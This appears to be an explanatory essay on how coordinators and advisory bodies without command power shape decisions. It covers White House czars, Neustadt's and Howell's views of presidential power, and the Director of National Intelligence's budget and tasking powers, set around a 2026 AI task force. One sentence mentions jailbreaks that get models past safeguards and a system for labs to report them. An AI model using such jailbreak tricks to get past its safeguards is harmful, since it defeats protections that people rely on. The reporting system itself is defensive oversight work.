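# AI coordinators and advisory boards without the power to command

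## What does it mean to coordinate without command?

On October 4, 2026, President Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate the federal AI effort and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Clayton's legal powers concern intelligence and do not allow him to order the Treasury to rewrite a rule or an AI company to hold back a model.

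Many of the people and bodies responsible for steering AI lack the power to command the organizations they try to influence. A White House adviser cannot direct a cabinet department, and a company's ethics board usually cannot stop a release. Directive authority is the legal power to give another body a binding order to act or to stop. Coordination is the work of aligning what several bodies do, and a coordinator is an official or body that has this job but little or no directive authority over the others. Advice is a recommendation that the recipient may lawfully reject, and an advisory body is one that gives advice. Constraint is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the coordinator or advisory body, so directive authority is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

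### Who holds the legal power

Congress gives most federal powers by statute to particular officers, such as the Secretary of the Treasury or the head of an agency. Those officers can issue rules, sign contracts, hire people and spend money. White House staff can do none of this in their own name. *Presidential use of White House "Czars"* (Pfiffner, 2009), the political scientist James Pfiffner's testimony to a Senate committee, compares the two groups to military line officers, who make decisions, and staff officers, who advise them. A White House aide may pass on an order from the President but cannot legally give one, and the weight of an aide's decisions depends on whether the President will back them.

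In 1937 the Brownlow Committee, which Franklin Roosevelt had set up to study the management of the executive branch, recommended a handful of presidential aides with "no power to make decisions or issue instructions in their own right". Roosevelt's 1939 executive order gave these aides "no authority over anyone in any department or agency", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014). The staff has since grown from six aides to hundreds, and some have become very powerful, but their legal position has hardly changed.

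The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, follows the same pattern. In it, Trump gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security a task on the secure deployment (putting into use) of the most advanced AI models, and required them to consult White House officials. The secretaries have the duty to act because they run the departments that can do so.

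Journalists call an official who coordinates one policy area across departments a "czar", though the title suggests much more power than the job carries. Pfiffner told the senators that czars control neither appointments nor budgets in the departments they coordinate. When a cabinet secretary disagrees, the czar can appeal to the President, but the President has limited time and the czar can appeal only so often.

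Authority inside an AI company comes from corporate law. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the law puts the board of directors in charge of the business. The board appoints a chief executive and leaves most decisions to that person, normally including when to release a model. Safety staff test the model and report what they find. Outside testers and ethics boards have whatever rights the company grants them by contract or in its own rules, often a right to give an opinion. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, the company was making its own decision about its own product.

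White House advisers and company ethics boards share a further weakness. The person they advise can usually abolish their post.

### Means of influence, from weakest to strongest

Many arrangements fall between bare advice and a binding order. The list below is ordered roughly by how hard it is for the recipient to act against the body's wishes.

1. Access to information lets a body raise a problem before a decision is final. The Super Intelligence Force plans a system through which AI labs would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
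2. Convening puts people in a room who would otherwise not talk. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information on software flaws that AI systems find, as described in Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).
3. Publishing exposes the recipient to outside pressure. The task force's leaders publicly warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated, Stan reported.
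4. Comply-or-explain is a duty on the recipient to follow a recommendation or give reasons for refusing, usually in public. Companies listed in London must follow the British corporate governance code or tell their shareholders why they have not.
5. Budget review lets a coordinator judge a department's request for money before Congress sees it. The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, the "drug czar", certifies whether departments' drug-control budgets are adequate.
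6. Clearance power holds up a decision until the body has reviewed it. On taking office in 2001, George W. Bush halted the publication of new federal rules so that Bush's own appointees could look at them first, an episode in Howell (2003), *Power without Persuasion*.
7. A veto stops the decision. When a President vetoes a bill, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to enact it anyway.
8. The power to appoint or dismiss reaches the person who decides. Harry Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur from command in the Korean War in 1951.

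The ranking is approximate. A clearance power becomes a veto if the delay lasts long enough, which may take only weeks for a company racing a rival to market. A budget certificate that the President's budget office ignores has less influence than a damaging report released when Congress is paying attention. The weak means also strengthen one another, since a body that convenes people learns things it can publish.

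Coordinators tend to have the means in the upper half of the list. A veto is a form of directive authority, because it is an order to stop. The power to dismiss can change decisions even when nobody uses it, because an official may give way if they expect to be fired for refusing. The President has this power over cabinet secretaries. A coordinator benefits from it only while the secretaries believe the President would take the coordinator's side.

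### Followed advice and changed decisions

Saying that a body constrained a decision means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For a given kind of decision, let *p* be the share that come out as the body wishes when it exists, and *q* the share that would have come out that way without it. The constraint is *p* − *q*. Counting accepted recommendations gives at best *p*.

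Suppose two ethics boards each make 100 recommendations. The first board's company adopts 90, but had already planned 85 of them. The second board's company adopts only 30, none of which it had planned. The first board has three times the acceptance rate, but it changed 5 decisions while the second changed 30. A board can have a high acceptance rate and little influence without anyone acting in bad faith. Advisers who want to stay useful learn what their client will accept and stop proposing the rest, which raises their acceptance rate but makes them less of a constraint on the client.

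Outside events can produce the same illusion of influence. If an advisory board had recommended that Anthropic withhold Mythos, the company would have appeared to follow the board's advice. But if the company's own worries about the model were enough to make it withhold Mythos anyway, the board would not have constrained it.

Counting formal refusals can also understate a reviewer's influence. An agency that expects to fail a clearance review may drop its plan before submitting it, leaving no objection or reversal on file, even if the reviewer is highly effective. Better evidence comes from a plan that was written before the body got involved and changed afterward, or from a comparison with similar decisions that the body did not cover. Testimony is less helpful because advisers like to claim credit and decision-makers like to think the ideas were their own.

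### Persuasion and the threat of command

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had served on Truman's staff, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that even the President, who has legal power, shares a coordinator's trouble getting people to act. This suggests that the trouble is not simply a lack of legal power. In an excerpt republished as *How powerful is the presidency?* (2012), Truman complains that he sits all day "trying to persuade people to do the things they ought" to do unprompted. Truman expected Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, to have even more trouble, because Eisenhower would give orders and nothing would happen.

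Neustadt starts from the Constitution, which he says created "separated institutions sharing powers". Congress, the departments and the President each hold part of what the others need to get anything done. So the President has to bargain, even with nominal subordinates, and "presidential power is the power to persuade". Greenstein (2010), in *Standing Neustadt on His Head*, lists the three resources that Neustadt thought a President bargains with: the formal powers of the office, a reputation among other politicians for skill and determination, and standing with the public. A President can gain leverage from the veto without using it, as Eisenhower did in 1959 by often remarking, "I am part of the legislative process".

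Neustadt called command a "painful last resort". In his account, people carry out a President's order without further persuasion only when the order is public and they are sure that the President personally gave it, understand what it requires, accept his right to give it, and control what they need to obey. Neustadt studied three orders that more or less met this standard: Truman's dismissal of MacArthur, Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and Eisenhower's use of troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock in 1957. Each came after softer methods had failed, and none achieved everything the President wanted. The Supreme Court struck down the steel seizure within two months.

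William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* is the best-known attack on this view. Presidents issued 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, about 130 a year, and Howell argues that many of them made policy that Congress would never have passed. The President acts first and alone, and opponents then need a majority, or usually two-thirds of both chambers, to undo the action, which they mostly cannot get. Truman, who complained about having to persuade people, ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948 without a vote in Congress. Neustadt's side can reply that the Army still had segregated units when the Korean War began two years later. Waterman (2024) writes in *The Initiator or Responder in Chief* that presidential power has been growing while presidents' ability to persuade has been shrinking, which is a puzzle for Neustadt.

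Howell claims that presidents can often do without persuasion. People sometimes add a stronger claim, that persuasion works only when a credible threat of command backs it. Some evidence supports the stronger claim. In October 2001, when a bill to put airport security under federal control looked doomed in the Senate, Bush threatened to do it by executive order. Congress passed an airport security law the following month, though the timing alone cannot show that the threat changed any votes.

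The stronger claim faces two problems. First, a threat of command is not always enough. When Bill Clinton threatened to lift the ban on gay people serving in the military by order, the Joint Chiefs of Staff fiercely opposed him, though they were legally his subordinates. Second, the threat behind a successful request need not be a threat of command. Greenstein reproduces notes of a March 1954 telephone call in which Eisenhower asked the Treasury Secretary to have a Texas oil magnate press Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, whom Eisenhower could not command. If friendlier talk failed, the oilman might threaten Johnson's Senate seat with a strong opponent in the next primary.

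Whether a threat is needed probably depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. A hospital wants to fix flaws in its software, so telling it about one is enough. But a lab asked to give up a month's lead over its competitors has a reason to refuse, so it matters what the person asking can offer or withhold.

A coordinator who takes up the job when events are already changing policy may look persuasive for reasons that have little to do with the coordinator. The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) holds that policy change rarely if ever depends on a President's power to persuade, and that successful presidents recognise and exploit opportunities that already exist. AI policy in 2026 offers some support for this view. Trump came into office promising to free the industry from government constraints, and Axios attributes the later turn towards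 controls to the arrival of models that could find security flaws very quickly.

If Neustadt is right, an AI coordinator's influence will depend on providing what agencies and companies need, such as a hearing with the President, early warning of an attack, or help in a dispute with another department. Two people in the same post should get different results, since influence also depends on personal reputation. Some decisions should change even though nobody could have ordered the change.

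On the threat view, a coordinator's influence depends instead on the government's legal powers. A coordinator would move federal agencies more easily than AI companies, because the President can usually instruct or dismiss agency heads, whereas the Constitution gives the President no "clear and immediate authority over private parties", in Howell's words. Companies would comply mainly where an existing statute lets the government punish them, and Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton's task force is concentrating on using current law. If a court stopped the government from using such a statute, cooperation would decline, even under the same coordinator with the same access to the President.

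Both views predict that a coordinator will lose influence once the President stops listening, so that common story does not show which view is right. Cases where the coordinator has something to offer but cannot threaten to have an order issued can show this, such as when a lab delays a model because a reviewer without legal power asked it to.

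## Can a White House czar change what agencies do?

White House czars before those for AI had a mixed record. Some won single decisions that the President cared about, against the wishes of a powerful department, but they had much more trouble changing what departments do year after year. The title was in use by September 1942, when a newspaper cartoon described by the Congressional Research Service showed Franklin Roosevelt's "czars" of prices, production and ships crowded onto one throne and wondering where the new economic czar would sit. Journalists have since given it to officials coordinating policy on energy, drugs, AIDS, the year-2000 computer bug and, with David Sacks and Jay Clayton, AI.

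### How czars get their posts

Most czars work in the White House Office, where a statute lets the President hire staff without the Senate's consent and decide their duties. The President may define the job in an executive order, as Barack Obama did for a director of urban affairs, or just announce it in a press release. Other posts that journalists call czars have a firmer legal basis. Congress created the drug czar's post by statute in 1988, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The Treasury created the "pay czar" by regulation in 2009.

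Counts of White House czars differ because the title is used loosely. Roll Call's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge* (2009) cites a Washington Post count of 18 new czars under Obama who needed no confirmation, in addition to four existing posts. At the October 2009 hearing where Pfiffner testified, Senator Claire McCaskill pointed out that a broadcaster's longer list included nine people the Senate had confirmed (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent*, 2011).

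The Constitution's Appointments Clause determines which officials need Senate confirmation. It covers "officers of the United States", whom the Supreme Court defined in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) as appointees who exercise "significant authority" under federal law. Justice Department lawyers take this to mean people who hold a continuing post with a share of the government's legal power, so that their acts bind others. The most senior officers need the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the President, a court or a department head appoint "inferior" officers without it.

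The Congressional Research Service applied this test to three posts. The director of urban affairs coordinated departments but could not bind anyone, and so was probably not an officer. The drug czar arguably is one, because Congress lets that official appoint officers and award grants. The pay czar arguably was one too. The test does not consider influence, so an aide without such powers is legally an employee even if the President always takes the aide's advice.

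### Power without accountability

Senator Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, made the constitutional case against czars at the Senate hearing. The Senate confirms cabinet secretaries, and Congress can question them in public. Collins argued that czars were taking over the secretaries' decisions without facing either check. Obama's legal counsel had told her the day before that the White House would not let czars with significant policy responsibility testify if they worked in the Executive Office of the President. Her best example was a law her committee wrote in 2007, which created a Senate-confirmed coordinator for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. George W. Bush and Obama both left that post empty and gave the same duties to a White House aide.

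Lee Casey, a former Justice Department lawyer, replied that advisers hold no office that requires Senate confirmation. A court would ignore a regulation that one of them signed, so a confirmed officer has to sign every binding decision. Casey said that whoever signs a decision is responsible for it, and Congress can summon that officer to defend it. The framers of the Constitution had considered making the President work through an official council of advisers. They rejected the idea and chose to control who could use legal power, leaving the President free to listen to anyone.

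Casey's legal argument is stronger, but part of Collins's complaint still holds. A secretary who signs an agreement that someone else negotiated may be unable to explain how it was reached. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's power to question an official does not legally depend on whether the Senate confirmed that official. Committees have sought testimony from presidential advisers on more than 70 recorded occasions, though a President can resist by claiming executive privilege, the right to keep some advice confidential.

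Casey and Senator Robert Bennett also disagreed about how easily the White House can force an agency to do something against its will. Casey said that in his limited experience it was quite difficult. Bennett, who had worked in Richard Nixon's Transportation Department, remembered pressing a proposal on Nixon's budget director, Caspar Weinberger. Weinberger left the room, ran into the White House aide John Ehrlichman, and came back to report that Ehrlichman had said no, which ended the meeting. Casey conceded that an aide could do this, but not on every issue, because agencies handle hundreds of important ones and few can go up to the President. He added that the cabinet officers had every right to demand an answer from Nixon in person. But Bennett said the transportation secretary once offended Ehrlichman and then did not see the President for two years.

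If Casey is right about the facts, the constitutional worry is smaller than Collins feared, and czars are also less useful than presidents hope.

### The drug czar and the Pentagon's budget

The drug czar, who heads the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), has a legal tool that most czars lack, the yearly certification of departments' drug-control budgets. *Drug Control* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes one round of this process. In early summer the czar told departments which programs to fund. ONDCP staff then reviewed early drafts and wrote to departments about what had to change. In the fall they reviewed the requests again before the President's budget office settled them, and the czar certified or refused. A czar who refuses must name the sum that would be enough, and the 1988 law says that the department head "shall comply", which, read literally,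 gives the czar the power to command.

In 1997 the White House drug czar, a retired general named Barry McCaffrey, tried to get the Pentagon to spend more on drug control. The Defense Department's draft budget for fiscal year 1999 gave drug control $809 million, down from $848 million the year before. In September McCaffrey asked for $141 million more, just over half of it to reduce coca production in the Andes and the rest for the National Guard, Mexico and the Caribbean. Defense Secretary William Cohen answered that the amounts were excessive and that the Pentagon could not expand the Andean work until Congress authorized it. On November 6 McCaffrey refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget request, a step that Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997) called unprecedented.

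Cohen did not treat McCaffrey's refusal as an order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight*, Pentagon officials hoped to get the White House to override him. McCaffrey himself appealed to the budget office and the President. In late December, the Pentagon and the budget office settled on $883 million, including about $75 million more for three of the four programs. The Pentagon also agreed to shift $15 million of expected savings to the fourth, the National Guard.

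So McCaffrey got a little over half of what he had asked for. Some of it might have come anyway, since the Pentagon had said in September that it might add anti-drug money once its overall budget was final. But there is fairly good evidence that he constrained the Pentagon, because it had written its plan before the quarrel and changed it afterward, and the new money went to programs he had named.

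Certification appears to have had less effect at the other three agencies that GAO studied. McCaffrey's office asked the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Customs Service to request more money for particular programs. Both submitted total requests in the fall that were more than $70 million lower than in the summer, but McCaffrey still certified them. ONDCP drafted a refusal to certify the health department's budget, calling for at least $450 million more for drug treatment and prevention. The department then took the unusual step of resubmitting its budget with about $192 million added, and McCaffrey certified it a week later. The President's budget office kept the new treatment money but cut other parts of the same agency's budget, leaving the final request slightly below what the department had asked for before the dispute. GAO concluded that certification had not raised the President's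 proposed drug budget at any of these three agencies.

The certificate therefore had some effect on what departments requested but less on what they received, which the President and the budget office decided later. It also gave McCaffrey a fixed date each year when a disagreement could reach them.

McCaffrey won his clearest victory without using the certificate. Congress had let the health secretary decide whether needle-exchange programs prevented HIV without encouraging drug use, and in April 1998 the department proposed to fund them. McCaffrey persuaded Bill Clinton not to authorize the plan, according to the Clinton Presidential Library's *(2018-0758-F Segment 1) Todd Summers*, a guide to one White House official's files. He prevailed even though he had neither the health department's scientific expertise nor the role Congress had given it.

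### An AIDS czar without access

Clinton appointed Kristine Gebbie as the country's first AIDS policy coordinator in June 1993. According to the Clinton Presidential Library's *HIV/AIDS Topic Guide*, her office was part of the White House Domestic Policy Council, and its job was to guide and coordinate federal agencies. Gebbie had no power to certify budgets. Deseret News' *Clinton Accepts Resignation of AIDS Coordinator* reported that she resigned after about a year, citing "conflicting expectations" of what an AIDS czar could do.

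Critics said Gebbie lacked access to the President and support inside the agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). They also said she had neglected to consult AIDS experts and activists, which she could have done without anyone's permission. Working in the White House clearly did not make her close to the President. McCaffrey, who ran a separate agency, had far more success with the same President.

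Clinton's *Statement on the Resignation of National AIDS Policy Coordinator Kristine Gebbie* (1994) said that, with her help, the government had spent more on care, prevention and research, approved new drugs faster, and required AIDS education for every federal employee. These were real changes in what agencies did, but a President's farewell tribute is poor evidence of who caused them, and Clinton had his own reasons to want them. The White House also seems to have doubted the value of the post. The Los Angeles Times' *Administration Officials Reportedly Preparing to Oust AIDS Czar* reported that officials were drawing up a list of successors but also discussing whether to replace the post with a staff job under the health secretary.

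### Tom Ridge before the department existed

Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, became the first White House homeland security adviser on October 8, 2001, four weeks after the September 11 attacks. The same day, President Bush issued an executive order that defined the job in detail. Ridge was to coordinate work across federal departments and with the states, but no department answered to him.

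People were dying at the time from anthrax sent through the mail. Ridge told the Senate committee that for three or four days the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health and others each gave the public their own account. He called everyone into the Roosevelt Room of the White House and told them that the White House would coordinate the message from then on. Ridge said this worked very effectively. Only his word supports that, but it is easy to believe, because the agencies gave up little by letting someone else manage the announcements, and a month after the September 11 attacks nobody could have doubted that Bush supported him.

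A single message is a much smaller request than a merger of agencies or a transfer of staff. For those, Bush went to Congress, which created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and Ridge became its first secretary. Pfiffner observed that the secretary has more resources than the White House adviser on the same subject. Yet even when Ridge was secretary, White House staff rejected changes to the department's organization that he thought his own people understood better.

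### Carol Browner and vehicle emissions

Obama made Carol Browner, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), his assistant for energy and climate change. She could not set emission standards, because the Supreme Court had held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act gave that responsibility to the EPA. Browner nonetheless led talks with the car industry in 2009, which Collins told the Senate committee had resulted in "very significant policy changes" in emission standards. Collins objected that Congress could summon the heads of the agencies involved, but "they are not the ones who made the deal". Casey answered that the agencies had made the deal, because nothing Browner agreed with the carmakers would bind anyone until the agencies acted.

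Both descriptions are accurate. Browner bargained, and the EPA and the Transportation Department then wrote binding rules. The case is therefore weak evidence that being close to the President can replace legal power. The companies had good reason to settle, because Browner's colleagues could regulate them whether or not they agreed. She may have reached a faster or better-coordinated bargain than the agencies would have alone, but the hearing doesn't show how the rules would have differed without her.

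### A czar who could give orders

In 2009, by contrast, the Treasury made Kenneth Feinberg Special Master for executive pay under the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bailout Congress had passed the previous fall. According to the Congressional Research Service, he could approve or reject pay for certain employees at firms that had received "exceptional" assistance. For other firms in the program, he could give advisory opinions on pay. He could also review earlier bonuses. The regulation made his final determinations binding and treated them as the Treasury's own.

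On the day of the Senate hearing, Feinberg announced deep pay cuts at the firms under his control. The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, joked that the pay czar should now be called the "National Pay Master". Feinberg did not need to persuade the companies or show that he had influence with the President. But his power was narrow, and a firm could escape it by repaying its aid.

The Senate had not confirmed Feinberg either. The bailout program's inspector general asked whether the Senate should have, since the Treasury Secretary seemed to have no real control over Feinberg's decisions except by dismissing him. The Justice Department concluded that Feinberg was an inferior officer, because his duties were limited and temporary and the secretary could remove him at will. Feinberg was one of the few czars discussed at the time who could bind a private company, and his post existed only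 because of a Treasury rule.

### When czars help presidents

In *Czars in the White House* (2015), Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos present czars as a way for presidents to cope with partisan deadlock and with a government so complex that no one department can handle a problem alone. Czars can get agencies to share information and work together. Appointing one also shows the public that the President takes a problem seriously, which may be useful to the President even if no agency changes what it does.

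In an essay on his research into czars over 40 years, Vaughn writes that to succeed, a czar should have a clear role, access to the President, knowledge of both the subject and how to manage, and time to study the problem before acting. Brookings' *Why an Ebola Czar Might Be Just What the Doctor Ordered* adds that czars tend to be stronger when the President wanted them than when Congress demanded them. In *The Policy Czar Debate*, Vaughn and Villalobos (2012) found that Obama's czars had produced as many frustrations as successes, and judged that their political and organizational drawbacks had outweighed the benefits.

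Part of the difficulty comes from the people a czar is supposed to coordinate. The presidency scholar Martha Kumar said in Government Executive's *Three Former Policy Czars Offer Advice for Ebola Point Man Ron Klain* (2014) that cabinet secretaries "naturally resent czars" because czars move decisions into the White House and make the secretaries' voices less important.

The four conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Vaughn and Villalobos's case chapters cover energy, drugs, AIDS, Bush's czars for the war on terror and Obama's White House staff. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, far more than a few case histories can cover. People looking back at a successful czar also tend to remember the role as clear and the access as good. And presidents give the most access on the problems they care about most, where agencies might well have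 acted without a czar. Nobody has a matching set of crises that presidents left to the departments to compare these cases with.

The energy czars of 1973 show how hard it is to separate the causes of a czar's success. Nixon appointed John Love, and then William Simon, who was more effective. At the cabinet meeting where he introduced Simon, Nixon compared Simon's authority to that of Albert Speer in Hitler's Germany. Arab states had begun an oil embargo between the two appointments, and Nixon had given Simon's office legal power to allocate fuel under a new statute. Simon's success could have come from his own skill, Nixon's support, the emergency or the statute, though Vaughn treats it as a lesson in access.

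A few cases can still rule out sweeping claims. Gebbie's year in office shows that a White House post does not guarantee influence, and the needle-exchange decision shows that a czar can make a difference.

### Closeness to the President as a substitute for power

The best evidence that closeness to the president can replace legal power comes from cases where an aide blocked something. Ehrlichman stopped a department's proposal with one word, and McCaffrey stopped the needle-exchange plan by winning one argument. In both cases the department needed White House approval, so an aide only had to get that approval refused.

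Getting a department to start something is harder, because it has to find money and staff and can comply slowly or in name only while the czar's attention is elsewhere. McCaffrey had a statute with the words "shall comply", fought publicly and appealed to the President, but still got only about half the money he wanted from the Pentagon. Ridge did get agencies to act, but his requests required few resources.

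Harold Relyea, a former specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told the Senate committee that Roosevelt had three successive czars for war production during the Second World War. In Relyea's account, William Knudsen had too little authority and Donald Nelson let his be diluted, but James Byrnes succeeded brilliantly, even though the Senate had not confirmed him. Byrnes was close to Roosevelt, but he too had more than access, because Roosevelt's executive order let him issue directives to departments. By 1944 Congress thought the post so powerful that it replaced it with a statutory one that required Senate confirmation.

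A czar's closeness to the President seems to substitute for the power to command mainly when the President could settle the matter with one decision and the agency already has to obey the President. It works less well for a long program of small decisions. With a company, its effect depends on what the agencies could do to that company, as in Browner's talks.

### When attention moves on

Presidents appoint czars when a problem is in the news, so a post that rests only on the President's interest can disappear quickly when the news changes. When Bush took office in 2001, the White House had to announce that his chief of staff had "made a mistake" about the future of the AIDS office. Windy City Times' *Bush Does the AIDS Office Two Step* (2001) reported that the office's functions would continue under a different structure, with one expert on loan from the health department. Partly to make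 the White House look smaller, Clinton had also staffed his AIDS work with people on loan, who are easy to send back.

In December 2011, after Browner had left, Congress barred the use of federal money for her post and three other czar posts, and it did so again in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Obama administration objected that a President may take advice from anyone in the White House, but the posts stayed unfunded.

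A statute gives better protection, at least for the office itself. ONDCP has outlasted every President who took an interest in it, but its operating budget and staff shrank every year from 2010 to 2018, when it had $18.4 million and 65 people, the lowest levels in two decades according to the Congressional Research Service. For fiscal year 2026, ONDCP (2025) requested $21.8 million and 72 staff. A statute also cannot make a President fill the post it creates. Neither Bush nor Obama ever appointed a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, although the post had a firm basis in law and a mandate to advise the President.

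## Does the Director of National Intelligence command the intelligence agencies?

The Director of National Intelligence does not command the intelligence agencies as a general commands troops, but has far more legal power than most White House czars. The director can tell the agencies what to collect and decides how much money to request for them. But most of the agencies' employees work for other departments, whose secretaries can hire, promote and reassign them. The law also makes it easier for the director to stop a department from acting than to make it act.

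### Why Congress created the post

Until 2005, the head of the intelligence agencies was the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* describes complaints about this arrangement. Directors found the other agencies so frustrating to manage that they concentrated on the CIA. The Secretary of Defense controlled an estimated 85% of intelligence spending, and the agencies that intercept communications and run spy satellites seemed to serve the armed forces better than they served civilian policymakers.

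In December 1998 George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told senior intelligence officials in a memo that the country was at war with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no people or resources spared. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 11 attacks, found that the memo had little effect on the other agencies, or even on the CIA, which Tenet did command. In July 2004 the commission recommended a new national director with control over the agencies' budgets. Congress created the post in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which President George W. Bush signed that December. The act gave the CIA a separate head who reports to the new director.

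Congress could have gone further and moved the agencies into a single department of intelligence, but did not. Benjamin Powell worked on the plans as a White House lawyer and then became general counsel to the first three directors. In *Legal Perspectives on Creating and Implementing the ODNI*, Powell (2024) writes that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had narrowed the options before the debate began. Congress gave Rumsfeld an under secretary for intelligence in 2002, and in 2003 he gave that official "authority, direction, and control" over the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Anyone proposing to take those agencies from the Pentagon would have had to fight Rumsfeld, Vice President Dick Cheney and the congressional committees that oversee Defense, and President George W. Bush decided against it.

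The Pentagon wanted to protect its own authority, but it also worried about delays in combat. Soldiers rely on intercepts and satellite images, and commanders did not want to wait for this intelligence while a civilian outside the military weighed their needs against everyone else's. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, helped hold up the bill in November 2004 until its sponsors added language protecting the military chain of command.

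Nine of today's 18 intelligence organizations are in the Defense Department, and seven are in the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury and Energy. Only the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) are outside any department. Mike McConnell, the second director, complained in 2007 that he had direct line management authority over only the CIA.

### Section 1018

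The 2004 act makes the director head of the intelligence community and requires the director to "oversee and direct" how agencies carry out the National Intelligence Program, the part of intelligence spending that serves the whole government. But section 1018 requires the President to issue guidelines so that the director uses these powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of department heads. The sentence that requires the director to oversee the program also refers to section 1018.

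Suppose the director orders the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to put 50 more linguists on one country. The director can cite the power to set priorities. The Secretary of Defense can reply that the linguists are Defense employees and that running the department is the secretary's statutory responsibility. Whether the order is lawful then depends on what "abrogate" means in section 1018, and the act does not define the word. If it means to abolish, the section only stops the director from taking over a secretary's job, and the order stands. If it also covers serious interference, a secretary can object to almost any unwelcome order.

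By 2011 no President had issued the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some people thought this was because directors had never used their powers aggressively enough to make the Pentagon ask for protection. If so, that would suggest the director had little influence.

In Powell's experience, the law seldom ruled out an option, and arguments about the director's role were mostly about policy and culture. He adds that calling an idea legally impossible, without saying why, was a classic way for agencies to resist it. If he is right, section 1018 probably helped the departments most by giving them something to cite in negotiations.

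### Building the budget

The director requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title sets out how that request is prepared. The director sends the agencies guidance based on the President's priorities, and they and their departments reply with proposals. The director then "develops and determines" a single budget and takes it to the President for approval, with any comments from the department heads. The old Director of Central Intelligence could only "facilitate" this work. The drug czar, by comparison, certifies budgets that departments write themselves.

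The director's control continues after Congress provides the money. The President's budget office must release it to the departments "at the exclusive direction" of the director. The Congressional Research Service concluded that a director could therefore withhold money from an agency that ignored the director's spending priorities. If a department's comptroller disobeys the director's instructions, the director must report this to the President and Congress within 15 days.

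This is the director's strongest power, but it has limits. The money still passes through the departments. The Secretary of Defense draws up a separate budget for military intelligence, and the director only "participates" in drawing it up. In 2010 James Clapper, the fourth director, wanted to prepare the national intelligence budget independently of the Pentagon's. Members of the House raised concerns, and by the end of 2011 Clapper had not done it.

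### Moving money

The director may move funds from one intelligence program to another after Congress has passed a budget. The new use must have a higher priority, and the move must meet an emerging need or make the work more effective or efficient. The President's budget office must approve the move, and the director must consult the department that loses the money. The old director could move funds only if nobody affected objected.

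Without the department head's agreement, the total that the director takes from a department or agency in one fiscal year must be less than $150 million and less than 5% of its money under the program. The 5% limit is the lower of the two if the department or agency has less than $3 billion under the program.

From an agency with $2 billion, the director can move less than $100 million, or 5%, without the secretary's agreement. For an agency with $12 billion, 5% would be $600 million, but because of the dollar limit the director can move only less than $150 million, or 1.25% of the agency's budget. If the director wants $200 million from this larger agency to watch a new missile program, and has already taken $40 million from it that year, the director can take just under $110 million more. The remaining $90 million or so requires the agreement of the department's secretary, or of a deputy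 chosen by the secretary to make the decision. If the director wanted to raise the money by ending the purchase of a satellite, the secretary would have to agree whatever the amount.

The limits therefore protect the largest agencies most. They also protect agencies more than they once did, because Congress has kept the $150 million limit since 2004 while the program's budget has nearly doubled from $43.5 billion in 2007.

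The director has more power over transfers that others want to make. Nobody may move any amount of money within the program without the director's prior approval, except under procedures the director has set.

### Moving people

Until December 2025, the director could also move staff if the President's budget office approved. The director could transfer up to 100 people from the agencies to a new national intelligence center, an office that brings together specialists on one subject, during the center's first year. The director could also send employees from one agency to another for up to two years, but had to work out the procedures with the departments concerned.

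The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) repealed this power, along with the power to create new centers. The director can still write binding personnel policies for the intelligence agencies. These can require officers to serve in more than one agency before promotion to certain posts, a system called joint duty. The director can no longer transfer a particular analyst who is needed this month, but can give analysts who want promotion a reason to work at another agency at some point in their careers.

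### Setting priorities

The director comes closest to commanding the agencies when deciding what they should find out. The statute lets the director set requirements for collection and analysis and "manage and direct the tasking" of both. When two agencies want the same satellite to look at different places, the director can decide where it looks.

The President can overrule the director, and the Secretary of Defense can take over tasking under arrangements agreed with the director. The director can give only "advisory tasking" to agencies outside the national program. Power over tasking also does not let the director run an operation. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs wiretapping inside the United States, the director can set priorities for what to collect but cannot direct the surveillance without separate authority.

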